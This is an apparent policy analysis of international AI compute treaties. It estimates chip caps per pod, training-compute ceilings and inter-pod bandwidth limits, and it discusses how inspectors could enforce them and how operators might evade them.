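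DeepSeek's 2025 layout would not have fitted under the cap. For every 144 chips used to generate answers, its traffic required about 105 more to process prompts, so a self-contained pod would have needed about 250. The company could have switched to something like the LMSYS layout, but only by redesigning a working system.

The table gives estimates of how many more chips an operator would need to do the same work under different caps, compared with a pod of 72 current chips. The figures for a cap of 8 come from the comparisons above and are probably too low for fast service. The fast-service figure for a cap of 16 is a guess between the values in the two neighboring rows.

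| Cap on chips per pod | Slow service, about 20 tokens per second per user | Fast service, 100 to 125 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.15 to 1.5 times as many | 2.2 to 4.4 times as many, or more |
| 16 | Up to 1.5 times as many | Perhaps twice as many |
| 72 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 128 | No clear saving | No clear saving |
| Several hundred | No clear saving | No clear saving |

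A cap of 16 would therefore leave ordinary chat affordable, since 20 tokens per second is already faster than most people read. The cap would do more damage to agents and to models that reason at length before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes over eight minutes at 20 tokens per second and 80 seconds at 125. Customers evidently value the extra speed, since Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast as the standard one.

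The table assumes current Nvidia chips. With H100s, which have less than half the memory of a GB200, a pod of 128 would probably do noticeably better than one of 72. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 weaker chips, three times the cap of 128, so China might see the cap as designed around Nvidia's products.

Drafters could avoid that by counting in H100-equivalents, but a limit of 128 would then allow between 50 and 57 GB200s, depending on whose speed rating the treaty used. The operator of a 72-chip rack would have to divide it. The layouts with 24 to 40 chips would still be legal, but the one with 60 would not. To keep a whole rack intact, drafters would need a limit of about 180 H100-equivalents, and they would have to weigh the benefit of the higher limit against what the same pod could train.

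If a treaty froze the maximum size of models, operators would need fewer chips for each copy as the memory of each new chip grew. Longer conversations would use some of the added memory, but a limit of 128 chips that was reasonable in 2026 could still be needlessly generous a few years later.

### A worked example

DeepSeek's traffic report makes it possible to check how many pods a real service needs. In 24 hours, its users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion, an average of about 7.0 million tokens per second in and 1.9 million out. One server could process 73,700 input tokens per second or generate 14,800 output tokens per second, so the service needed about 95 servers for input and 131 for output. The total of roughly 227 servers agrees with the average DeepSeek reported. At the busiest time, DeepSeek used 278 servers, or 2,224 chips.

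If chips were equally productive in pods of any size, those 2,224 chips would make 7 pods of 320, 18 pods of 128, 31 pods of 72 or 139 pods of 16. A pod of 128 would have 16 servers, with about seven processing prompts and nine generating answers.

The assumption of equal productivity fails for the smallest pods. At 8 bits, the model does not fit on one H800 server, so the service could not run under a cap of eight chips without stronger compression. A pod of 16 can hold one copy of the model but not two, so the same chips would have to both read prompts and write responses. If that made each chip a third less productive, the service would need 209 pods, which is over 1,100 more chips than it would need at equal productivity.

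Newer hardware reduces the number of chips needed. Each GB200 handles about 7,280 tokens per second when serving the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 20 tokens per second per user. At that rate, about 1,500 chips, or 12 pods of 128, could carry DeepSeek's 2025 traffic at its peak. This estimate is approximate because DeepSeek's users received more output per input token than the benchmark assumes.

### What small pods and small sites cost

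Some companies already generate answers on very small groups of chips. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai sell fast versions of their models using software called TileRT. SemiAnalysis measured TileRT at 340 tokens per second for a single user on one eight-chip B200 server. The best earlier result in its data for that test was 181, from a GB300 rack. But each TileRT server handles one request at a time and relies on other servers to read the prompts. Both companies also run TileRT inside larger clusters they already had, so these examples show that small groups can be fast, but not how much it costs to put each group in its own building.

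Small pods also need more spare capacity, even when they are in the same building. More than half of the tokens that DeepSeek's users sent, 342 billion of 608 billion, were text the system had already processed and saved to disk. In coding sessions, the share can reach about 99 percent. If a slow link prevents pods from sharing these saved results, each user has to return to the same pod, or another pod has to process the whole session again. For a session of 140,000 tokens, the new pod could have to process all 140,000 instead of about 1,100.

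When users cannot move freely between pods, each pod has to handle its own peaks in demand. A pod of 16 H100s running the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits has room for 66 coding sessions. If sessions start independently, the operator can plan for an average of only about 52 to be reasonably sure of not running out, which leaves about a fifth of the capacity idle. A pod of 128 has room for almost 900, and keeping the risk of running out the same leaves only about 6 percent idle. However, a failed chip interrupts fewer users in a small pod.

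Separate buildings add much larger costs. Suppose DeepSeek's 2,224 chips were in 139 buildings of 16. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so the company would need 695 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost almost $70 million a year, compared with about $39 million for the chips at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used in its accounts. With 18 buildings of 128 chips, the staff would cost $9 million. In practice, the operator of 139 sites would leave them unattended and send technicians when something broke, which means longer outages and more spare equipment. One spare eight-chip server per building would add 50 percent to the hardware at sites of 16 chips, but 6 percent at sites of 128.

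The 139 buildings would together draw about 2.8 megawatts of power, which is modest for a data center, but each would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup supply. A large hall can keep one spare generator for every ten in use, while a site that needs only one generator has to buy a second to get the same protection.

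## How much a permitted site could train on its own

Small pods make serving more expensive, so companies would push for a high cap. But a larger pod can also finish a forbidden training run sooner. Drafters therefore need to know how much a permitted pod could train without connecting to any other site.

### How long a group of chips needs

The proposed treaties count the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and prohibit runs above a fixed number, the training ceiling. A group of chips reaches the ceiling in this many days:

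days = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilization × 86,400)

Speed is each chip's rated FLOP per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and one another.

Scher and colleagues cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from inspectors, who can then monitor them. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, including any model that existed before the agreement.

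The case for exempting 16 H100s assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which the proposal calls realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them at half that speed perform about 1.37 × 10^21 in a day. An unsupervised owner could therefore reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

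Two years is an estimate. The chips would need one year at their full rated speed, which no operator achieves, and four years with 16-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. The longer time for 16-bit arithmetic depends on how the draft counts FLOP. Inspectors would calculate both the 16-bit equivalent and the number of operations in the format actually used, and take the higher figure. An 8-bit operation therefore uses as much of the allowance as a 16-bit one, although it is less precise.

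The table gives the time that other groups of chips would need under MIRI's assumptions. It treats the GB200 rack as 160 H100s.

| Group of chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 64 H100s | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
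| 128 H100s | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 18 hours | 7.3 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |

### What a serving pod could train

A pod of 128 H100s, large enough to serve most current models efficiently, could reach MIRI's ceiling in three months. One GB200 rack would take about ten weeks, or nine by Nvidia's rating. Even 32 GB200s, the number in the cheapest serving layouts in the May 2026 tests, could reach it in about five and a half months. A ceiling of 10^24 therefore requires monitoring pods sized for efficient serving.

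Slow connections between pods would not prevent this, because a run inside one pod doesn't use them. To enforce MIRI's ceiling at a declared site with pods of 128 chips, inspectors would have to check what each pod is computing, for example by rerunning some of its declared work. A network cap alone would be enough only if the ceiling were higher.

The resulting model would be far from the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that a run of 10^24 would cost around a million dollars. A pod of 128 H100s could match R1's computation in a year, but it would need 125 years to match the largest runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

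Post-training is a bigger problem for the exemption. Sixteen H100s reach the 10^23 FLOP ceiling on post-training in about 73 days, so an exempt site could exceed it without anyone having a reason to visit. Drafters would have to cut the exemption to between one and two H100s to stretch that time to two years, which is impractical. The ceiling matters because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but want to prevent large modifications to them.

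Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 1,280 GB allowed at an exempt site is enough to train a model of at most 80 billion parameters, unless the operator finds ways to use less. Post-training by reinforcement learning would take longer than 73 days, because the chips run at low utilization for much of the time while they generate text for the model to learn from. But a determined owner could make large changes to a medium-sized open model.

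### The ceilings in other proposals

Other proposals set much higher ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four give thresholds: MIRI's draft, a proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and the "Compute Pause Button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

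The table converts the speed limits to H100s at their 16-bit speed. The last column shows how many H100s would reach each ceiling in two years, calculated from the formula with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

| Proposal | Training ceiling in FLOP | Speed at which licensing or monitoring begins | Highest speed allowed | H100s that reach the ceiling in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
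| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 16 H100s | None stated | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | About 100,000 H100s | None stated | 160 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s | 16,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s | 16,000 |

The figures for the Pause Button are less firm than the others. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict ceiling, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a figure that would trigger closer scrutiny. Their cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP per second comes from the same set of examples. The two figures are inconsistent, because a cluster of that speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in little more than two days.

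At 50 percent utilization, the fastest cluster permitted under Miotti's limits would need more than six years to reach the training ceiling, compared with less than eight months under Aguirre's. However, Aguirre's speed limit applies to a running AI system and is not meant to enforce the training ceiling. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe a separate rule for clusters with fast internal links, under which hardware capable of 10^18 FLOP per second or more would need regular permission from a remote authority to continue computing.

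The number of chips a speed limit allows depends on the numerical precision at which their speed is measured. *How to not build AGI*, from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, but this is true only if the H100's speed is measured at 16 bits and the B200's at 4 bits. At 16 bits, the same limit would allow about 440 B200s.

The ceiling largely determines whether an exemption can accommodate commercial serving. With a ceiling of 10^24, the exempt group is so small that some large models do not fit on it and others run inefficiently. With 10^25, a pod of 128 H100s could stay exempt, because a forbidden run would take it two and a half years, and a GB200 rack would be right at the limit. With 10^27, every serving layout described above would fall far below the limit. A single number could then be both the exemption threshold and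 the pod limit, as in the Commerce Department's 2023 example.

A higher ceiling restricts training less. A run of 10^25 FLOP is two and a half times the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and one of 10^27 is twice the size of the largest runs of 2025, so a treaty with the highest of these ceilings would not have stopped any model trained by then. Exempt sites of 160 chips would also be more useful than sites of 16 to anyone who secretly combined them.

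The 10^24 figure is older than MIRI's draft. *Taking control* (2023) recommended it as a global cap and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti also helped write an earlier draft treaty with the same ceiling, which a co-author posted as *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. That text defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. If inspectors converted in proportion to bit length, four 8-bit operations would count as one 32-bit operation, and 16 H100s would need eight years instead of two to reach the ceiling.

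### The dispute over 16

One early reader of MIRI's proposal thought a limit of 16 H100s was a bit too low. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat one of those runs with 16-bit arithmetic. The reader suggested 64 chips, which would take about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

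Scher replied that he and the reader were assuming different ceilings on training compute. MIRI wants to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, 500 times smaller than the run the reader considered, and 64 H100s could finish one in six months. He also recommended calculating with 8-bit arithmetic, which cuts the reader's estimate from 50 years to 25. Another reader objected that allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms was not enough, and a third pointed out that a frontier run would not fit in the memory of so few chips.

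Both calculations are sound, so the disagreement is over whether the ceiling should be so far below what companies have already trained. MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it, but argues that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would need. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's accuracy at guessing text improves with the size of the training run, do not settle this, because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and because it is hard to tell what a given accuracy means for real abilities. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and admits that even 10^24 FLOP would be a gamble.

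That uncertainty is a good argument for caution, but it could justify a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP as easily as 10^24. Official thresholds have been much higher. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs only above 10^26 FLOP. A commenter on MIRI's post suspected that regulators had based their figures on political feasibility rather than an analysis of safety. A ceiling also has to be enforceable, and MIRI concedes to its critics that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000.

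Scher and colleagues have several reasons for exempting 16 H100s, besides sparing small users. A secret training run lasting two years would be somewhat impractical. Training that 16 chips can finish in a realistic time probably poses little risk, as long as the treaty also restricts research. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find.

The last reason conflicts with the others. A limit of 8 H100-equivalents, which the draft mentions as a possible revision, would double the time needed for a forbidden training run, from two years to four. It would still exempt one eight-chip H100 server, but not a pair. But inspectors would have to find many more sites, and MIRI already says that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

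Two years is also short compared with the decades that MIRI thinks the treaty might have to last, so a government that intended to cheat could wait. The treaty's protection is that one such site would produce only one modest model in two years, so a cheater who wanted more would need many sites.

### How better algorithms erode the cap

The same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year, because researchers find more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. MIRI has since noted that the recent trend looks much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the efficiency gain that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

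MIRI expects a treaty to take a year or two to come into force. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP now, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. The ceiling would have to fall to about 10^23 FLOP to keep its original effect, and the exemption would have to fall with it, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two.

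The table shows how soon a cap would have to shrink to a single H100 to keep the same abilities two years out of an exempt site's reach. The middle column is only illustrative.

| Starting cap | Threefold saving a year | Tenfold saving a year | Sixtyfold saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 8 months |
| 160 H100s | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 16,000 H100s | 8.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |

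Making a cap a thousand times higher extends its life by only about six years at the slowest rate of progress, and by less than two years at the fastest. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a similar discovery came during the treaty, governments might have little warning that their cap was out of date.

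### How better chips erode it

Counting in H100-equivalents stops an owner from replacing 16 H100s with 16 B200s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 11 months. But it does not stop the permitted cluster from becoming cheaper and less conspicuous as chips improve. Keep the Future Human cites a study that found the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $170,000 three years later, and more people would own one. It would probably also draw less power, which would make it easier to hide.

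New number formats could weaken the cap even if its size stayed the same. A B200 performs twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, but its total processing performance is the same in both formats. If developers learned to train mostly in 4 bits, seven B200s, which together equal about 16 H100s, could therefore reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in one year instead of two. The resulting model might be no better, because the operations would be less precise.

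### Who could revise the numbers

Because the cap loses its value this quickly, someone must be able to lower it. In MIRI's draft, the emergency procedure for resizing covered clusters also applies to the training ceilings, but the United States and China can each veto keeping a change beyond thirty days. A training run can last two years, so an emergency cut would do little unless both governments let it continue. A government that had just found a more efficient way to train would have a strong reason to veto the extension.

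The draft treaty that Miotti helped to write relies on a conference held in Geneva at least once a year. That might be often enough if algorithms improve threefold a year, but is unlikely to be if they improve sixtyfold. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators empower an expert panel to revise the ceiling quickly. The panel would give models a broad set of tests and lower the ceiling when a new model matched an earlier one's results with less computation. If the new model needed a fifth as much, the ceiling could fall by a factor of five. Tying revisions to evidence would be an advantage over annual bargaining, but the panel would learn of an improvement only after someone had trained a model with it. Tests are also imprecise,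 so Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin.

Lowering the threshold can work only up to a point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as it drops, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer hardware would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

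### Why MIRI also restricts research

For this reason, MIRI's draft limits research as well as hardware. It restricts work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. It also allows restrictions on approaches other than today's deep learning, since some of these might need far less computation. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

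A cap on chips is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by itself, because researchers can test many ideas on modest hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reaches this conclusion after cataloging past innovations and calculating how many would have been possible under various limits. A cap may slow progress more in the future. If past trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, far more than an exempt site could have under MIRI's draft. Researchers might respond by using their chips more efficiently or running them for longer.

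Enforcing the restrictions on research would sacrifice some of the privacy that makes a network cap attractive. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing auditors inside some organizations. They consider this feasible partly because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the essential group probably numbers in the hundreds.

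That estimate assumes people do the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the work themselves. A company could then use permitted serving pods to search for better training methods without exceeding either the cap on chips or the training ceiling.

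## Limiting the connections between groups of chips

If a thousand pods of 128 H100s each could exchange data freely, they could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about six weeks, while a single pod would need 125 years. A cap on pod size therefore needs to be paired with an inter-pod limit, a ceiling on how much data per second may pass between a pod and anything outside it.

### A worked example with Llama 3.1 405B

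Scher and Thiergart derive an example limit from the figures Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming pods of 128 H100s. Llama's gradient has 405 billion numbers of two bytes each, or about 810 GB, and each batch took 6.2 seconds. In ordinary training, each pod therefore has to send and receive about 131 GB per second.

When a pod of chips serves a model, only text has to move in and out of the pod. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. Meta reported that 16 chips could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would process 40,000 tokens per second, which requires 85 KB per second. Answers need only about 17 KB per second, because the chips generate tokens more slowly than they process prompts.

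Almost any limit between 85 KB and 131 GB per second would hamper ordinary training. Low-communication training is harder to restrict. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange updates once every 100 batches and compress each one a hundredfold. A pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. Both assumptions are extrapolations. The experiments on less frequent exchanges mostly used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the experiment on compression fine-tuned an existing model instead of training a new one.

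They set the limit at 1 Mb/s in each direction (125 KB/s), about one and a half times what serving needs. An exchange of updates that has to finish in about ten minutes would take 18 hours, making training about 105 times slower. Meta trained Llama on the equivalent of about 125 of these pods, which under the limit would together get little more done than one pod alone.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 100 batches. In 18 hours a pod could process more than 10,000 batches on its own, and if a model still learned well with that many batches between exchanges, the limit would not slow training. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart relied on used at most 500 batches between exchanges.

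A cheater could also divide the model among the pods by layers. Between Llama's layers, each token is a list of 16,384 numbers. Even if a developer designed a model with lists of only 5,000 numbers, a 1 Mb/s link would carry 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the lists a hundredfold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

### What a limit of 1 Mb/s would disrupt

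The link that slows the exchange of gradients also slows the loading of model weights. Loading Llama's 810 GB of weights into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, and loading Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about 144 days. At 400 Gb/s, a normal speed inside a data center, Llama would load in 16 seconds.

Scher and Thiergart would solve this with the two-position switch on the pod's outside connection, which could open the fast link at set times, such as once every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange updates at each opening, but this would add little because the slow link already allows a compressed exchange every 18 hours. Hourly openings would be much riskier because about 580 of Llama's training batches fit into an hour, close to the 500 that researchers have already tried between exchanges. Drafters should therefore worry more about how often the fast link opens than about how long it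 stays open.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a checked loading server as an alternative. The operator sends the weights to a server that the inspectors trust, and the server forwards them to the pod only after confirming that the pod is allowed to have them. The operator could then load a model at any time, but companies would resist putting their weights on a machine they do not fully control. Loading a model only requires fast traffic into the pod, so the outgoing link could stay slow under either arrangement.

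Agents cause a different problem because they search the web, run code and call other services while they work. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops verification tools, proposes that a pod only receive requests and return answers. To search the web, the model would write the request into its answer, and an ordinary server outside the pod would run the search and send the result back as a new request. Lucid expects most text services to need modest reengineering. The change would be much more disruptive for staff who debug software or fine-tune models directly on the chips.

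Images, audio and video need more bandwidth than text, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to accommodate them. They suggest restricting most pods to text and watching the others more closely, or letting models accept images but return only text.

### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported a test of the idea on real chips. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, and joined them with a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the data passing over the link, and a separate machine stored the counts and raised an alert if they were too high.

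For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, and a small mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 3.7B. For serving, they ran one model that answered questions in text, one that generated 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images and one that generated five-second videos. They also trained the Llama model with a low-communication method, in which the servers exchanged updates once every 500 batches.

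| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with no traffic in between |
| Serving text | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Under 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |

Training therefore moved at least 200,000 times as much data per second as serving text did. Part of this difference comes from the training method, which spread a single copy of the model over both servers, so both weights and gradients had to cross the link.

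Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (Mb/s), which an operator with unusual needs could negotiate. For their own cluster, they chose a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), eight times Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s, and set an alert for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour.

Low-communication training reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still stood out. This was an easy case to catch because the servers exchanged updates less often but did not also compress them a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart assume a cheater would. With that much compression, the whole run would have moved only about 1 GB, less than the alert allows in an hour, and a cheater could have sent it slowly and steadily instead of in bursts. Larger models have larger updates, so a large run would be harder to hide. But the prototype does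 not show that the alerts would catch someone who was trying to stay below their thresholds.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses. Their test used four chips and small models, which poorly represent a commercial cluster, and the links inside each server were about a twentieth as fast as in a well-equipped one. Their program took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. It also ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the results. A hard limit in separate equipment would avoid the last two problems.

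They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. This may be the most important omission. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which produces the same kind of traffic as serving. Scher and Thiergart have a similar concern about synthetic data. If most of the computing used in training shifted to generating text for models to learn from, pods could do that part at full speed without exceeding the limit.

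### A busy pod needs more than the limit allows

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the traffic of a full-size serving pod, and their estimate exceeds their own limits. They assume 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. The pod would need 1.4 MB/s, which is above their hard limit of 1 MB/s, slightly above the top of their default range, and more than eleven times Scher and Thiergart's limit.

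Even 10,000 tokens per second may be too low, since SemiAnalysis measured 14,125 per chip for the same model on a GB200 rack. At that rate, a pod of 72 chips would need 2 MB per second. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for serving is much lower because it comes from a 2024 test in which each H100 processed only about 300 input tokens per second.

DeepSeek's actual traffic from February 2025 supports the same conclusion. A pod of 128 H800s carrying its share of that traffic would have received about 1 megabyte per second and sent about 270 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would have left most of the pod's chips idle.

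This narrows the gap between the bandwidth needed for serving and for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put DeepSeek-R1's gradient at 1.34 TB and guess that a training batch takes about ten seconds. If a cheater exchanged updates a hundred times less often and compressed them a hundredfold, each pod would need to send about 13.4 MB per second. That is less than ten times what serving needs, compared with about 150 times under Scher and Thiergart's figures. A limit loose enough for a busy serving pod would therefore slow this low-communication training perhaps tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

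Compressing the text would restore most of the gap. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably shrink from 17 bits to less than one. At one bit each, the 72-chip pod would need only 90 KB per second, which fits under their limit. But compression that strong requires a language model on each side of the link to predict the text, which uses computing power and adds delay. Ordinary file compression would save much less. The operator would also have to compress the text before encrypting it, because encrypted data looks random and does not shrink.

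Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data would be simpler. In the SemiAnalysis tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompts were about eight times as long as answers. At that ratio, the 72-chip pod would receive 1.28 MB per second but send only 160 KB. A pod in a training run must both send its updates and receive the average, so the slower direction determines its speed. An outgoing limit of 160 KB per second would therefore slow low-communication training about 84-fold, even with a much looser limit on incoming data. Services with longer answers would need a higher outgoing limit. Raising it to DeepSeek's 270 KB per second would reduce the slowdown to about 50-fold.

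Lucid takes the opposite approach and proposes a much looser limit of 1 Gb/s for each 72-chip rack. It allows four bytes per token, then triples the total to cover encryption, formatting and failed transmissions, and gets 5 to 6 MB of incoming text per second. Prompts full of images could need 30 to 60 MB per second. An AI research tool produced these calculations, and Lucid has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

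Lucid relies on two other obstacles to stop companies from training models about ten times as large as the ones they serve. A model with 60 trillion parameters would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks during training, so the racks would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token. A router would also send each request to a random pod, which would make it hard to deliver those results to the right place. Lucid estimates that training would take at least 350 times as much computing time as usual. But that could fall to 25 times if the operator could choose which pods sat behind each router, so inspectors would have to assign the pods.

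These obstacles do little to prevent training of smaller models. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of one GB200 rack even during training, and 1 Gb/s is almost ten times what low-communication training of that model needs. Random routing would not help much either, because every pod needs the same averaged update. It would also make serving more expensive, because a pod that had saved a user's session would rarely receive that user's next request.

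The table compares the three limits. It uses Scher and Thiergart's 13.1 MB per second for low-communication training and two bytes per token for serving.

| Limit for each pod | Time to load Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a busy 72-chip pod's text it can carry | Slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 75 days | About 10% | 105-fold |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 9 days | 70 to 80% | 13-fold |
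| 1 Gb/s (Lucid) | 1.8 hours | All | None |

Drafters would also need to scale the limit to the size of the pod. A pod with half as many chips serves half as much text. It also takes twice as long to process each training batch, so it needs only half the data rate to keep up with a training run. If every pod had the same limit, an operator could weaken the rule by making its pods smaller, as long as the model still fit in each one.

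### Ways to enforce the limit

The simplest method is to unplug the fast cables that leave a pod and keep one slow connection. But ordinary Ethernet runs at 1 Gb/s or more, at least a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's limit, so the remaining cable still needs a device to slow it down. Their two-position switch would do this, and a camera could record its position. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

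Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* examines where inspectors could attach devices that copy traffic for later checking. Like these taps, bandwidth limiters can miss data that leaves through the storage network or the connections that staff use for maintenance. Data centers vary in how they separate these networks, and inspectors would have fewer paths to cover where each network has its own cables.

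Cankaya notes that an operator could hide messages in unused parts of data packets or in their timing, which makes it difficult to record traffic completely. This is less of a problem for a limiter, because anything hidden inside the packets counts toward the same allowance as everything else. But inspectors learn much less from a limiter. It cannot show which model a pod is serving, whereas the recording system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would let them check the work itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only coarse properties, such as the split between training and serving, is not enough to stop covert development.

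Many data centers could start with the switches they already have, since network equipment can usually limit traffic through a change of settings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple software monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks to deploy. These may be enough for a company that wants to demonstrate restraint voluntarily, but they are too weak for a treaty between rivals because the operator could change the settings back. O'Gara and colleagues add that a switch or network card only has information about the devices plugged directly into it, so no single one can confirm how a whole cluster is connected.

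Inspectors would therefore want their own device at the edge of each pod. Lucid suggests that where trust is low, each side could supply a limiter, with the two installed in series on the same cable. The stricter one would set the speed, so neither side would have to rely on the other's device to enforce the limit.

Another option is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each tray, one of the slim servers that slide into a rack. Cisco, which sells security software for these cards, points out that rules on a DPU are harder for a server's user to tamper with than rules on the server's main processor. This protects a cloud company from its customers, but under a treaty the suspect may be the server's owner, who can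 open the rack and replace the card.

A DPU should be able to limit traffic easily, because it only has to count the data and hold back the excess. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a harder task, computing a fingerprint of everything that crosses a 400 Gb/s link. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a DPU, reached only about 162 Gb/s at that task.

Covering every connection is harder, because NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists four network adapters in each tray besides the DPU. A 72-chip rack has 18 trays, so inspectors would have to disconnect 72 adapters or route them through a limiter. This would not interfere with serving inside the rack, because the chips there communicate over NVLink, a separate network. But a pod of 128 H100s consists of 16 servers that use their network adapters to work together. Limiting each server would break up the pod, so the limiter has to go on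 the cables that connect the pod to the rest of the building.

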